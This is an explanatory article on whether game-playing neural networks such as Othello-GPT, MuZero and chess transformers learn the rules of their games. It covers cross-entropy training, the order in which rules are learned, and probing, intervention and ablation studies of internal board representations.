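# What neural networks learn about rules, and whether their weights can be read as rules or reasons

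## Rules, weights and what it means to learn without being told

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from a large collection of numbers, called weights, which an automatic procedure adjusts using examples. Programmers write the procedure and choose the examples, but nobody writes down what the network should do in each case. Even so, a network trained only on records of legal board games can end up making almost no illegal moves, as if someone had given it the rules. Researchers and philosophers disagree about what such a network has learned, whether anyone can find the rules in its weights, and whether "rule" is the right word for what they find. Board games are useful for studying these questions because their rules are short, public and exact.

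The rules are easy to find in an ordinary chess program. Apple's *MBCMoveGenerator.mm*, a source file from the company's Chess application, gives the knight eight lines, one for each jump, such as one column across and two rows up. The rook gets four lines, each of which repeats a one-square step until the edge of the board or another piece stops it. A shared routine rejects any step that leaves the board or lands on a piece of the same colour. The file does not itself exclude moves that expose the player's own king, but it has a separate function for detecting check. Before deleting one of the knight's lines, a programmer could say exactly which moves would disappear.

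Adding a neural network to a game program need not change this. AlphaZero, the program that the company DeepMind built for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), contains a network that proposes moves, but a hand-written simulator of the rules removes every illegal one. The fact that AlphaZero never plays an illegal move is therefore no evidence about its network. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its successor, MuZero, which works without most of that help. MuZero receives a list of legal moves only for the current position on the board. It does not filter the network's proposals in the hypothetical positions it searches, and it does not need to, because the network quickly stops proposing moves that never occur in its training games. MuZero matched AlphaZero's strength in all three games.

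Othello-GPT goes further by using no rule code at any point. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained this small network to predict the next move, using only sequences of Othello moves. Its most probable next move is almost always legal.

### Weights, activations and training

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is the neuron's activation, which becomes an input to neurons in later layers.

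*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a network small enough to check by hand. It adds three digits using three neurons. The neurons have no nonlinear function, which keeps the arithmetic simple. The names in the table are only labels.

| Neuron | Weights on the three digits | Activation for 1, 2, 3 | Activation for 4, 5, 6 | Weight on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
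| Pair | 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 15 | 1 |
| Last digit | 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

The two columns of weights stay the same whatever digits go in, while the activations change with every input. If a rule that covers every position in a game appears anywhere in a network, it must therefore be in the weights, since only they are common to all positions. The state of a particular board can appear only in the activations.

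Training changes only the weights. The designers decide in advance how many layers and neurons the network has and how they connect. Othello-GPT's weights start as random numbers, so the untrained network's predictions are useless. Li and colleagues did not supply the geometry of the board either, so at the start nothing in the network marks two neighbouring squares as neighbours. The training procedure compares each prediction with the move that came next in the game record, works out for every weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made that move more probable, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. After many repetitions the procedure stops and the weights stay fixed.

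### From a list of moves to a prediction

Othello-GPT is a transformer, the kind of network used in ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer takes a sequence of items from a fixed vocabulary, such as the words and pieces of words that a chatbot uses. Othello-GPT's vocabulary is 60 of the board's 64 squares, leaving out the four in the centre because they have discs on them from the start.

The model first replaces each move with a list of 512 numbers, a vector called the move's embedding. Training sets these numbers too. GPT models also add a vector for the move's place in the sequence. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Each move in the sequence has its own such vector.

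Othello-GPT has eight layers, and each makes two additions to the residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, a layer turns the stream $h$ into

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h'),$$

leaving aside a rescaling step. Because layers only ever add, the stream at any depth equals the embedding plus the sum of everything earlier layers wrote. Researchers can therefore take a prediction apart into contributions and ask which component supplied which.

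$\mathrm{Attn}$ stands for attention, which carries information from one move's vector to another's. Attention computes three shorter vectors from each vector in the stream, called the query, the key and the value. It multiplies a move's query by the keys of that move and all earlier ones, then turns the scores into proportions that add up to one. These proportions determine how much of each move's value goes into the sum that attention adds to the stream. Later moves contribute nothing, so a prediction cannot use them. Othello-GPT runs eight of these calculations, called heads, in parallel in every layer.

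$\mathrm{MLP}$ stands for multi-layer perceptron, a block of ordinary neurons that works on each move's vector separately:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2.$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of weights, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are offsets that training also sets, and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. Each row of $W_1$ belongs to one neuron and determines which combinations in the stream activate it. The matching column of $W_2$ determines what the neuron adds to the stream when it is active. The Othello-GPT neurons discussed in later sections are neurons of this kind.

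After the eighth layer, one more table of weights converts the vector of the latest move into 60 scores, and a standard formula (the softmax) converts the scores into probabilities. The softmax never gives a square a probability of exactly zero, so an illegal move can only become very improbable, whereas Apple's code rejects it outright.

### The rules of Othello

In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on a board with eight columns, labelled A to H from left to right, and eight rows, numbered 1 to 8 from top to bottom. *Rules and notation*, a chapter of an Othello handbook, gives the starting position as black discs on D5 and E4 and white discs on D4 and E5. Black moves first.

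A move is legal if the square is empty and, in at least one of the eight directions, an unbroken line of one or more opposing discs connects it to a disc of the player's own colour. The player must then flip every disc in every such line to his own colour. Discs that end up between two enemy discs only because of this flipping stay as they are. A player passes only when he has no legal move, and the game ends when neither player has one.

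In the sample game of the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, Black opens at C4. The white disc on D4 now lies between C4 and E4, so it turns black. It is White's turn, and the middle of the board looks like this:

| | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | *legal* | – | *legal* | – |
| 4 | – | black | black | black | – |
| 5 | – | *legal* | black | white | – |
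| 6 | – | – | – | – | – |

White has three legal moves, all of which use the white disc on E5. A disc on C3 traps D4 along the diagonal, one on E3 traps E4 in the column, and one on C5 traps D5 in the row. D3 is illegal even though it touches three black discs, because each of the three lines through them ends on an empty square instead of a white disc.

Suppose the disc on D5 were white instead of black. No real game reaches this board, since after one move there are always four black discs and one white, but the rules still determine where White could play. C5 would become illegal, C3 and E3 would stay legal, and B3, D3 and F3 would become legal. So changing the colour of one disc changes whether White can play on four squares, and only one of them, C5, is next to D5.

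What Othello-GPT receives at this point in the game is one item: C4. The input does not include the four starting discs, the colour of any disc or the fact that one has flipped. The vocabulary also has no word for a pass, so later in a game the number of moves does not always reveal whose turn it is. Yet a network that predicts legal moves must put its probability on C3, E3 and C5. (Li and colleagues use a mirror image of the official layout, with C5, D6, E3 and F4 as Black's opening moves. The game is otherwise the same.)

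### Probes, interventions and ablation

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to test whether some fact can be read from them, such as whether square D5 is black, white or empty. The researchers run many games through the trained network, record the residual stream after each move, and label each recording with the true state of D5, which a conventional program can work out. They fit the probe to some of the recordings and count its errors on the rest. A linear probe computes one weighted sum for each possible answer and picks the largest. A nonlinear probe has neurons of its own, so its successes are harder to interpret, because the probe may be computing the answer itself. This is a serious worry in Othello because the list of moves completely determines the board, so a sufficiently powerful probe could replay the game from any activations that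 merely preserved the list. Li and colleagues therefore fitted the same probes to a network with random weights, for comparison. Barez and colleagues recommend another safeguard, which is to train the probe on random labels as well and see how much better it does on the real ones.

Even a perfect score from a simple probe doesn't show that the network uses what the probe finds. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, that the probe and the network are separate models, and that early work largely assumed the network did use it. In the adding network, the pair neuron and the last-digit neuron both have a weight of zero on the output, which comes entirely from the total neuron. Yet a probe on the pair neuron recovers the sum of the first two digits without error, and a probe on the last-digit neuron recovers the third digit. A researcher with only these two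 results would naturally but wrongly conclude that the network adds the first two digits and then adds the third.

Geiger and colleagues built that case on purpose, but something like it also occurs in large networks. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on one part of the image-and-text model BAGEL was at least 99.9 per cent accurate at every layer, yet changing the activations along the directions the probe identified had no selective effect. The paper attributes this to the information being entangled with the model's general abilities. The same kind of change did have a selective effect in a second model, Chameleon-7B, a difference that the probe scores alone would not have revealed.

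An intervention deliberately changes activations or weights to test whether the output changes as an explanation predicts. In what Geiger and colleagues call an interchange intervention, the network runs on one input, but the activation at one place is replaced with the activation from a different input. Suppose the adding network receives 1, 2 and 3, and the pair neuron is set to 9, its value for 4, 5 and 6. If the network added the pair's sum to the last digit, the output would be 9 + 3 = 12. It stays at 6, so the explanation fails. Li and colleagues do something similar with Othello-GPT. They adjust the activations until the probe's prediction for one disc changes colour, let the network finish its calculation, and compare the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. In the position above, turning D5 white should make C5 improbable and B3, D3 and F3 probable, a pattern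 that general damage to the network would be unlikely to produce.

Interventions have their own weaknesses, and *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) names two that earlier researchers had raised. An intervention may be incomplete, so that later layers can still recover the fact it was supposed to remove, which can produce a null result. It may also be unselective and damage some other property that goes along with the target, and that damage can produce a large effect on the output. An effect that matches a precise prediction is therefore better evidence than one that is only large.

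Ablation, the bluntest intervention, switches off a neuron or another part of the network by setting its activation to zero or to a reference value such as its average. In the adding network, ablating the total neuron makes every answer 0, while ablating the pair neuron has no effect. Researchers use ablation mainly to test proposed circuits, which are sets of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. Barez and colleagues call a circuit necessary for a behaviour if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if it can reproduce the behaviour when everything outside it carries activations from a different, corrupted input. They say that few circuits are compact, necessary and sufficient, and that a typical one explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in behaviour. An ablation that has no effect also doesn't show that the ablated part does nothing, since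 the network may have another part that does the same job.

### Three questions about a learned rule

The claim that a network has learned the rules of Othello can mean three different things, and they need different evidence.

One question is whether the network's behaviour matches the rule, which anybody can test from outside by counting illegal moves. Such a match is called conformity, whatever produces the behaviour. Apple's move generator and AlphaZero as a whole both conform to the rules for the knight. The machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981 would too, and it looks up each of its intelligent-looking answers in an enormous memorised table.

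A further question is whether anything inside the network corresponds to the rule. Probes, interventions and ablation can help answer this, but finding the board in the activations would not be enough, because the board is only what the rule applies to. The rule itself would have to be a computation in the weights that leads from boards to legal squares in the same way across boards. The rule could be explicit, meaning that it is stored as a statement that the system reads when it acts. It could also be what the philosopher Martin Davies calls tacit knowledge, meaning that it is not written down anywhere but corresponds to a single internal cause of all the behaviour it covers.

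Experiments can help answer whether such a thing counts as a rule the network knows, or as a reason it has for its moves, but they can't settle the question, because the answer also depends on what knowing and having a reason require. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) draws on recent philosophical work about the more modest notion of representation. In that work, an internal state represents something only if it helps cause the relevant behaviour in a way that explains why the behaviour succeeds. By that standard, the pair neuron of the adding network represents nothing, however well a probe reads it. It is harder to say whether a state that meets the standard amounts to knowledge of a rule. Apple's eight lines for the knight cause the program's legal knight moves and explain them, but few people would say that the program has a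 reason to move its knights that way.

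## How training on legal moves produces legal play

Othello-GPT's training only makes the recorded moves more probable, and nothing in it refers to legality. Legal play results from the formula that scores the network's predictions together with records that contain no illegal moves.

### The loss and its minimum

The formula is the cross-entropy loss. If the player's next move is $y$ and the network gave it probability $p(y)$, the loss is

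$$L = -\ln p(y).$$

A prediction made with complete certainty has a loss of zero if it is right, and the loss grows without limit as $p(y)$ approaches zero. Suppose that in some position players choose each move $m$ with frequency $q(m)$. The average loss there is

$$-\sum_m q(m)\ln p(m) \;=\; -\sum_m q(m)\ln q(m) \;+\; \sum_m q(m)\ln\frac{q(m)}{p(m)}.$$

The first term on the right depends only on the players. The second is never negative and is zero only if $p$ and $q$ are identical. A network therefore minimizes its average loss by reproducing the players' frequencies.

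Othello-GPT's main training set consists of games in which a program picks legal moves at random. Li and colleagues describe the games as a uniform sample of all complete games, but such a sample would favour moves with more possible continuations. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) checked a later corpus of 990,623 random games by grouping those that share their first five moves. No group of 400 or more games showed a clear departure from an even spread of next moves. If a position has $K$ legal moves, each is therefore played with frequency $1/K$, and the best prediction gives each a probability of $1/K$ and every other square zero. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) describe the trained network's output this way.

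Take a position with eight legal moves. The table gives the average loss for several predictions over the 60 squares in the vocabulary.

| Prediction | Average loss | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread over all 60 squares | 4.094 | 2.015 |
| Even spread over the 8 legal moves | 2.079 | 0 |
| 1% on illegal moves, the rest spread evenly over the legal ones | 2.089 | 0.010 |
| 0.1% on illegal moves, the rest spread evenly over the legal ones | 2.080 | 0.001 |
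| 0.1% on one legal move, the rest spread evenly over the other seven | 2.567 | 0.488 |

The minimum average loss is $\ln 8 = 2.079$, because nothing in the record predicts which legal move was chosen at random. Almost all of the improvement on an untrained network comes from moving probability off the 52 illegal squares. But moving the last one per cent lowers the loss by only 0.010, while overlooking a single legal move raises it by almost fifty times as much. Probability on illegal squares raises the loss only because the total must be one, which leaves less for the legal moves.

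### Why the last errors fade slowly

The scores that go into the softmax are called logits. With $z_i$ for the logit of move $i$,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad L = -z_y + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - o_i,$$

where $o_i$ is 1 for the move in the record and 0 for every other move. The gradient is just predicted minus observed probability, and training pushes each logit in the opposite direction.

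Suppose the network gives each of the eight legal moves a probability of about 0.125 and gives some illegal move 0.001. The record shows one of the legal moves. Training pushes that move's logit up with a strength of 0.875 and pushes the logits of the other seven legal moves down with a strength of 0.125 each. It pushes the illegal move's logit down with a strength of only 0.001. A single record therefore pushes down each legal move the player didn't choose 125 times as strongly as the illegal move.

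Repetition separates legal moves from illegal ones. A legal move gets the large upward push one time in eight and the small downward push the other seven times, and these cancel exactly. An illegal move never gets an upward push, so its tiny downward pushes accumulate. No example marks a move as illegal, so the only evidence against an illegal move is that it never appears in the examples.

Training lowers the probability of an illegal move more slowly as that probability shrinks, because the gradient on the move's logit equals the probability it still has. In a simplified case where training adjusts the logits directly, the probability falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps, so going from 1% to 0.1% takes ten times as long as going from 10% to 1%. Actual times will differ because real training changes logits only through weights that many moves share, and common training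 methods rescale the gradients. Even so, removing the small probability that remains would reduce the loss very little.

Othello-GPT's most probable move is illegal in only about one in ten thousand positions, so the remaining errors are easy to miss if one checks only that move. When Cao and colleagues instead sampled each move from the network's probabilities, 885 of 1,000 games were legal throughout. This implies an average risk of about 0.2% per move of playing illegally, which adds only about 0.002 to the loss.

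### From many positions to one computation

After the opening, the same position almost never recurs with different moves, so the pushes rarely cancel at a single position. If a sequence of moves occurs only once in the training games, memorising the recorded next move and predicting it with certainty gives the lowest loss on it. But Othello-GPT has about 25 million weights and its random training set contains 20 million games of up to 60 moves each, so it can store at most a small part of them. To lower the loss further, the same weights have to work for many positions, and the pushes cancel across those positions. Li and colleagues also removed every game that began with a particular one of the four opening moves from the training set, and the network still predicted legal moves after that opening.

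The rule of Othello reaches the minimum, but so does any other computation that gives the same answers in the positions that occur in the games. The mathematics therefore doesn't determine which shared computation training will find.

It is harder to learn which moves are legal from games between experts. If eight moves are legal but strong players never choose five of them, the best prediction gives those five a probability of zero, the same as illegal moves, because neither kind appears in the games. Othello-GPT made far more illegal predictions after training on championship games than after training on random ones, but the championship set was also less than a hundredth the size, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of expertise.

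A network can still pick up the difference between illegal moves and bad ones. A move that is bad in one position may be excellent in a similar one, so its absence from the training data depends on details of strategy, whereas a rook never moves diagonally. With enough data, this difference can be sufficient for a network to learn legal play. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network of about 270 million weights on more than 500 million chess positions, each labelled only with the move that the chess engine Stockfish rated best. On 2,000 ordinary test positions, every move the network chose was legal, although no code filtered out illegal moves. Unlike Othello-GPT, however, this network receives the full board as input, so it does not need to work out where the pieces are.

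### Learning chess from game records

Researchers tested networks on bare lists of moves before Othello-GPT. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained a 12-layer transformer on records of real chess games in a notation that gives only squares. The entry f1b5 means that whatever stands on f1 moves to b5. The notation omits the type of piece, in this case a bishop, which can be determined only from the earlier moves.

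For each of 1,000 tests, the researchers gave the network the first 51 to 100 moves of a game it had not trained on, followed by the starting square of the next move. They checked whether its most probable ending square was legal. They left out pawns, whose moves are too limited to be a good test. In a second version, they gave the starting square of a different piece that could legally move. The last three columns sort the illegal answers from the first version, except for a handful where no piece could have reached the square.

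| Training games | Legal, piece that moved | Legal, another piece | Wrong way for that piece to move | Path blocked | Own king left in check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 65.5% | 168 | 48 | 40 |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 85.8% | 16 | 30 | 25 |
| 200,000 | 97.7% | 91.9% | 1 | 10 | 12 |

The network did worse with the other piece, for which a sensible player might have had no good move. Toshniwal and colleagues also tested whether it could find all the legal squares. If there were five, for example, they counted how many of the network's top five predictions were legal. Even after training on 200,000 games, it scored only about 86%. They attributed this to real games showing "meaningful" moves rather than every legal one. We would expect this from the training loss, because a network that matches how often experts play each move must assign low probability to legal moves they rarely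 play.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) describes a later chess network that predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time without being given the starting square.

### Which rules come first

The errors in Toshniwal and colleagues' results suggest that the network learns some rules before others. With more training games, it almost stops making moves of the wrong kind for the piece, while moves along blocked paths and moves that leave the king in check decline much more slowly. According to the researchers, the later rules take longer to learn because they depend on several pieces at once, and the network has to work out each piece's position from the list of moves.

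Mészáros and colleagues followed a single network through training and found a similar progression. Its probabilities were roughly uniform at first, then concentrated on moves of its own pieces. Next, its top choice became legal, and later it gave substantial probability to legal moves in general. Most of the change came in the first million training steps, after which the network slowly approached perfect legality. This fits a gradient that shrinks as the error shrinks. On 1,000 puzzles with unusual sets of pieces, the trained network made four illegal moves, all of which moved a pinned piece, one that was shielding its own king from attack.

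A network may not be learning the rule early in training. The small network in *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers* (2026) learns sequences in which the item after every plus sign must repeat the most recent even number. For about the first 7,500 of 20,000 steps, its loss falls, but how often it breaks the rule hardly changes. During that time it learns how common each item is and how to tell the plus sign from the others. A falling loss is therefore poor evidence that a network is learning a particular rule.

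Artificial languages show that the order in which networks learn rules also depends on how the rules are built. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) combined a sentence grammar with restrictions on which words go together, so that a man may walk but a telephone may not. Their transformers learned the grammar first, then which verbs suit which nouns, and finally which adjectives do. *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026) reports that the number of rules for each symbol affects both the order and the speed of learning. In one case, the training time needed to learn patterns among symbols with the same parent in the grammar's tree grew in proportion to the size of the vocabulary, while the time needed to learn the information in the first two symbols grew with the cube of that size.

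In ordinary chess data, it is hard to tell whether networks learn rules about the king late because the rules are complicated or because they seldom come up. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, tested the effect of frequency using positions where the player to move is in check, which make up about 7% of boards. They kept the replies to check in the game records but excluded the network's predictions of those replies from the loss. In these positions, the resulting network put 0.48 of its probability on moves that ignored the check, compared with 0.02 for a normally trained network. Excluding the same proportion of predictions at random caused no comparable delay in learning, so the lack of these particular examples was responsible.

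The network had not failed to learn chess in general. When more than one reply to check was legal, its favourite among the legal ones was the move in the game record 64% of the time, close to the normal network's 68% and far above the 30% expected by chance. What it lacked was the constraint. Marosi and Antal give a formula for how much the remaining examples can make up for the missing ones. If training keeps a fraction $f$ of the replies to check, the odds of a legal reply are

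$$\frac{f + \tau}{1 + \tau}$$

times those of a normally trained network at the same stage, where $\tau$ measures how much the rest of the data contributes. In their chess networks $\tau$ fell from about 0.15 early in training to about 0.014 later. A network with a tenth of the examples therefore has about 22% of the normal odds at first, but only about 11% later on. The better the network gets at everything else, the further it falls behind on the rule with few examples.

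The network can catch up quickly, though. After Marosi and Antal restored the missing predictions, it moved a third of its probability away from replies that ignored the check within the first million items of training data. A million items is 0.9% of the data a network starting from random weights needs to reach a moderate level on the same rule. The network needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn an artificial rule with scrambled move labels as it did to learn the real one. Both rules are equally hard to learn from scratch, so the earlier training had prepared the network for the real rule in particular.

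The same work gives a reason to doubt that the network was learning one rule. A player can block some checks by putting a piece in the way, but not a check from a knight. The researchers took a small network that had seen no checks and trained it on 3,072 replies to knight checks. Its probability of a legal reply to knight checks rose from 0.57 to 0.90, but where blocking was the only legal reply, it fell slightly, from 0.39 to 0.35. Training on blocks then raised that figure to 0.89. The rulebook has one requirement, that a player must not leave the king in check, but this network learned it in separate pieces, which is evidence against a single internal cause for all the behaviour the rule covers, at least at this stage of training.

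### What AlphaZero and MuZero start with

AlphaZero and MuZero also improve by adjusting weights. Both start with some of the rules of chess, though popular accounts often say they learned the game from nothing.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that they gave AlphaZero's search perfect knowledge of the rules, which it uses to work out the position after each hypothetical move, recognise the end of a game and score the result. The rules also shape the network's input, which includes castling rights and repetitions, and its output, which gives a probability to each of 4,672 chess moves. There are 73 moves for every square of the board (56 in the style of a queen, eight in the style of a knight and nine special pawn promotions). Code that applies the rules then removes the illegal moves and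 rescales the probabilities of the rest.

What AlphaZero learns is how to choose among legal moves and how to judge who is winning. Its loss is

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \ln \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

$v$ is the predicted result, $z$ is the real one, and the last term keeps the weights $\theta$ small. The middle term is cross-entropy again, but its target $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is the share of the search spent on each move rather than a single recorded move. If a program removes illegal moves before it computes this loss, their logits don't affect the loss and their gradient is zero. The network would then never learn to avoid illegal moves, and wouldn't need to, because the program already removes them.

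MuZero keeps the search but replaces the simulator inside it with three learned functions. The first turns recent boards into a hidden state, a set of activations that represents the position. The second computes the next hidden state from the current one and a possible move. The third predicts move probabilities and the likely result. During training, Schrittwieser and colleagues run these functions five moves ahead and compare the predictions with the search results and outcomes from real games.

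| | AlphaZero | MuZero | Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Recent boards and the state of special rules | Recent boards | List of moves |
| Next position in the search | Rule code | Learned | No search |
| Legal moves | Rule code throughout | Rule code for the current position, learned within the search | Learned |
| End of the game in the search | Rule code | Learned | No search |
| Training target for moves | Search results | Search results, up to five moves ahead | Next move in the record |

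MuZero gets some information about the rules of chess, so describing it as working "without any knowledge of the game rules" is too strong for that game. Its designers chose a way of encoding chess moves, and its practice games run in an environment that supplies the legal moves and the final result. Because its search picks its first move from those legal moves, an illegal move always has a training target of zero. So does any legal move that the search never tries. MuZero's training, like training on expert games, therefore does not fully separate illegal moves from unpromising ones. This hardly matters for playing well, because a good search should avoid both.

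MuZero had to learn how moves change the position, at least as far as its predictions depended on it. But Schrittwieser and colleagues did not require its hidden state to match the real board, or even to contain enough information to reconstruct it. If the predictions of moves and results are right, the loss is the same whatever the hidden state looks like.

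## What a game-playing network represents: the board, the legal moves and the rule broken

Neither Othello-GPT's training nor MuZero's requires the network to represent the board. But whether an Othello move is legal depends on where the discs are and what colour they are, so a network that receives only a list of moves might work out the board to make its prediction. Researchers use the term "world model" for an internal representation of the state of a game or environment when the network never receives that state as input. They looked for the board in Othello-GPT first, and later for traces of the rules.

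### Looking for the board

Li and colleagues first measured how often the network's top prediction was an illegal move in games outside the training set. The rate was 0.01% after training on random games, 5.17% after training on about 112,000 championship games and 93.29% before any training. For a copy trained without games opening with C5, the rate was 0.02% in games with that opening. Its training games may have reached some of the same boards, since different orders of moves can lead to the same board, but its input contained only the moves.

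The researchers then fitted probes that classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the error rate at the best layer.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes did little better than guessing the colours of the pieces. About 53% of the squares were empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest at random would be wrong about 23.5% of the time. The nonlinear probe was nearly perfect on the network trained on random games, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in an essentially nonlinear form.

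The untrained network provides partial evidence against the objection, repeated in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that the nonlinear probe may have worked out the board itself. The untrained network's activations also retain some information about the moves, but the nonlinear probe recovers hardly more from them than the linear probe does. Training must therefore have put the information into a form that a small probe can use.

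### Changing the board

To find out whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues edited the latest move's activation vector in small steps until the probe's output for one square changed. They did this at layer 4 and again at every later layer, because attention keeps bringing in information from earlier moves, whose vectors still match the old board. In one example, the next layer restored the disc's original colour, and the new colour lasted only after the researchers repeated the edit.

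To score the network, they took its top $N$ predictions, where $N$ was the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal squares in that list plus the legal squares missing from it. The average across 1,000 test cases was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they did not edit the activations. Each illegal square in the list takes the place of a legal one and counts as two errors, so the edited network misplaced about one square in every 17 cases.

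In a second set of 1,000 cases, the edited boards were impossible to reach in a legal game, like the board with a white disc on D5 in the earlier example. The average was 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it. This is hard to explain by memory of similar positions, since the training data contains no such positions.

Li and colleagues also used the edits to test which squares affect a given prediction. In the network trained on random games, changing one of the discs that made a predicted move legal greatly reduced that move's probability, while changing other discs mostly had little effect. In the network trained on championship games, many other discs mattered too, as one would expect if it predicts good moves and not just legal ones.

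### Mine and yours

The network's representation of the board turned out to be much simpler than Li and colleagues thought. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) fitted linear probes to the same network, but labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours") rather than as black or white. This raised the probes' accuracy from about 75% to 99.6%.

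The labels matter because the player to move keeps changing. Let $m$ be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for one that belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be 1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. A disc is black when $mt = 1$ and white when $mt = -1$. If the network stores $m$ and $t$ as separate directions in the residual stream, a linear probe can only compute a score of the form $am + bt + c$:

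| Whose disc | Whose turn | Colour | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | Black | black | $a + b + c$ |
| Yours | White | black | $-a - b + c$ |
| Mine | White | white | $a - b + c$ |
| Yours | Black | white | $-a + b + c$ |

The scores of the two black cases add up to $2c$, and so do the scores of the two white cases, so no choice of $a$, $b$ and $c$ can put both black cases above both white ones. A nonlinear probe can multiply $m$ by $t$, which explains why Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes succeeded where their linear ones failed. This multiplication is needed to recover the colour the probes were trained to predict, but the network itself does not need to do it.

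This way of describing the board is strange to a human spectator. When Black opens at C4 in the sample game, D5 stays black but changes from "mine" to "yours" because it is now White's turn. D4, the disc that flips, is "yours" both before and after the move. In general, the discs that a move flips keep their label and all the others swap theirs. But these labels are convenient for predicting legal moves, because a single rule covers both players: a line of yours must end in one of mine. If the network used colours, it would need a separate rule for each player.

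A linear representation is also easy to edit. Nanda and colleagues simply added a multiple of the probe's direction for the new state to the residual stream at every layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, p_d,$$

where $p_d$ is the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They used the same way of counting errors as Li and colleagues.

| Edit | No edit | Step-by-step edit with the nonlinear probe | Adding one vector |
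|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The probe contributes only a fixed direction to add for each square and state, so there is little reason to worry that the probe, rather than the network, is computing the state of the board.

### How much of the board the moves give away

A probe score can still look more impressive than it is, because much of the board is obvious from the list of moves. A square is occupied once someone has played there, and many discs never flip. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) trained classifiers on facts such as which player placed a disc on a square and how long ago, without working out any flips. They were correct about 80% of the time.

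The linear black-or-white probe scored only 74% in Garg's tests, so it is no evidence that the network keeps track of flips. The linear mine-or-yours probe scored 99%. Garg expresses this as a share of the distance between the simple classifiers and a perfect score,

$$\frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}},$$

which comes to 92%. His nonlinear black-or-white probe covered only 45% of the distance, but he trained it on fewer positions than Li and colleagues had used. Their own score of 98.3% would cover about 91% of the distance from the same floor. With either set of labels, then, the network's activations contain the results of the flips.

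The network's representations of the 64 squares also share structure. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) treats squares and disc colours as distinct concepts. Its probe has one vector for each square and one for each state a square can be in, and combines them, so "mine" has the same vector on A1 as on F6. When Cao and colleagues fitted such a probe to Othello-GPT, it was 99.2% accurate with 56,582 adjustable numbers, compared with 99.4% for an ordinary linear probe with 98,304.

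### Flips, passes and the end of the game

Othello-GPT has only eight layers, too few to update the board one move at a time through a game of up to 60 moves, as an ordinary program would, so it has to combine many moves at once. Nanda and colleagues found some of the steps. Attention in the first layer spreads information about which squares have been played, and raises the accuracy of a probe for whether a square is empty or occupied from 76.8% to 98.9%. Some attention heads attend to every second move, so that each takes in only the moves of the player whose turn it is or only the opponent's.

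The input does not mark passes, so attending to every second move should go wrong after one. This may be one reason the network predicts illegal moves more often after a pass. In Garg's tests, its top prediction was legal in 99.94% of positions overall but in 98.67% of positions after a pass, so its error rate there was more than twenty times as high.

The network also represents which discs the latest move has flipped. When Nanda and colleagues subtracted the "flipped" direction for the square of a disc that had just flipped, the network's predictions largely changed to those for a board where the disc had not flipped. Measured against that board, the average number of errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49. The effect was clear but weaker than that of editing the board directly.

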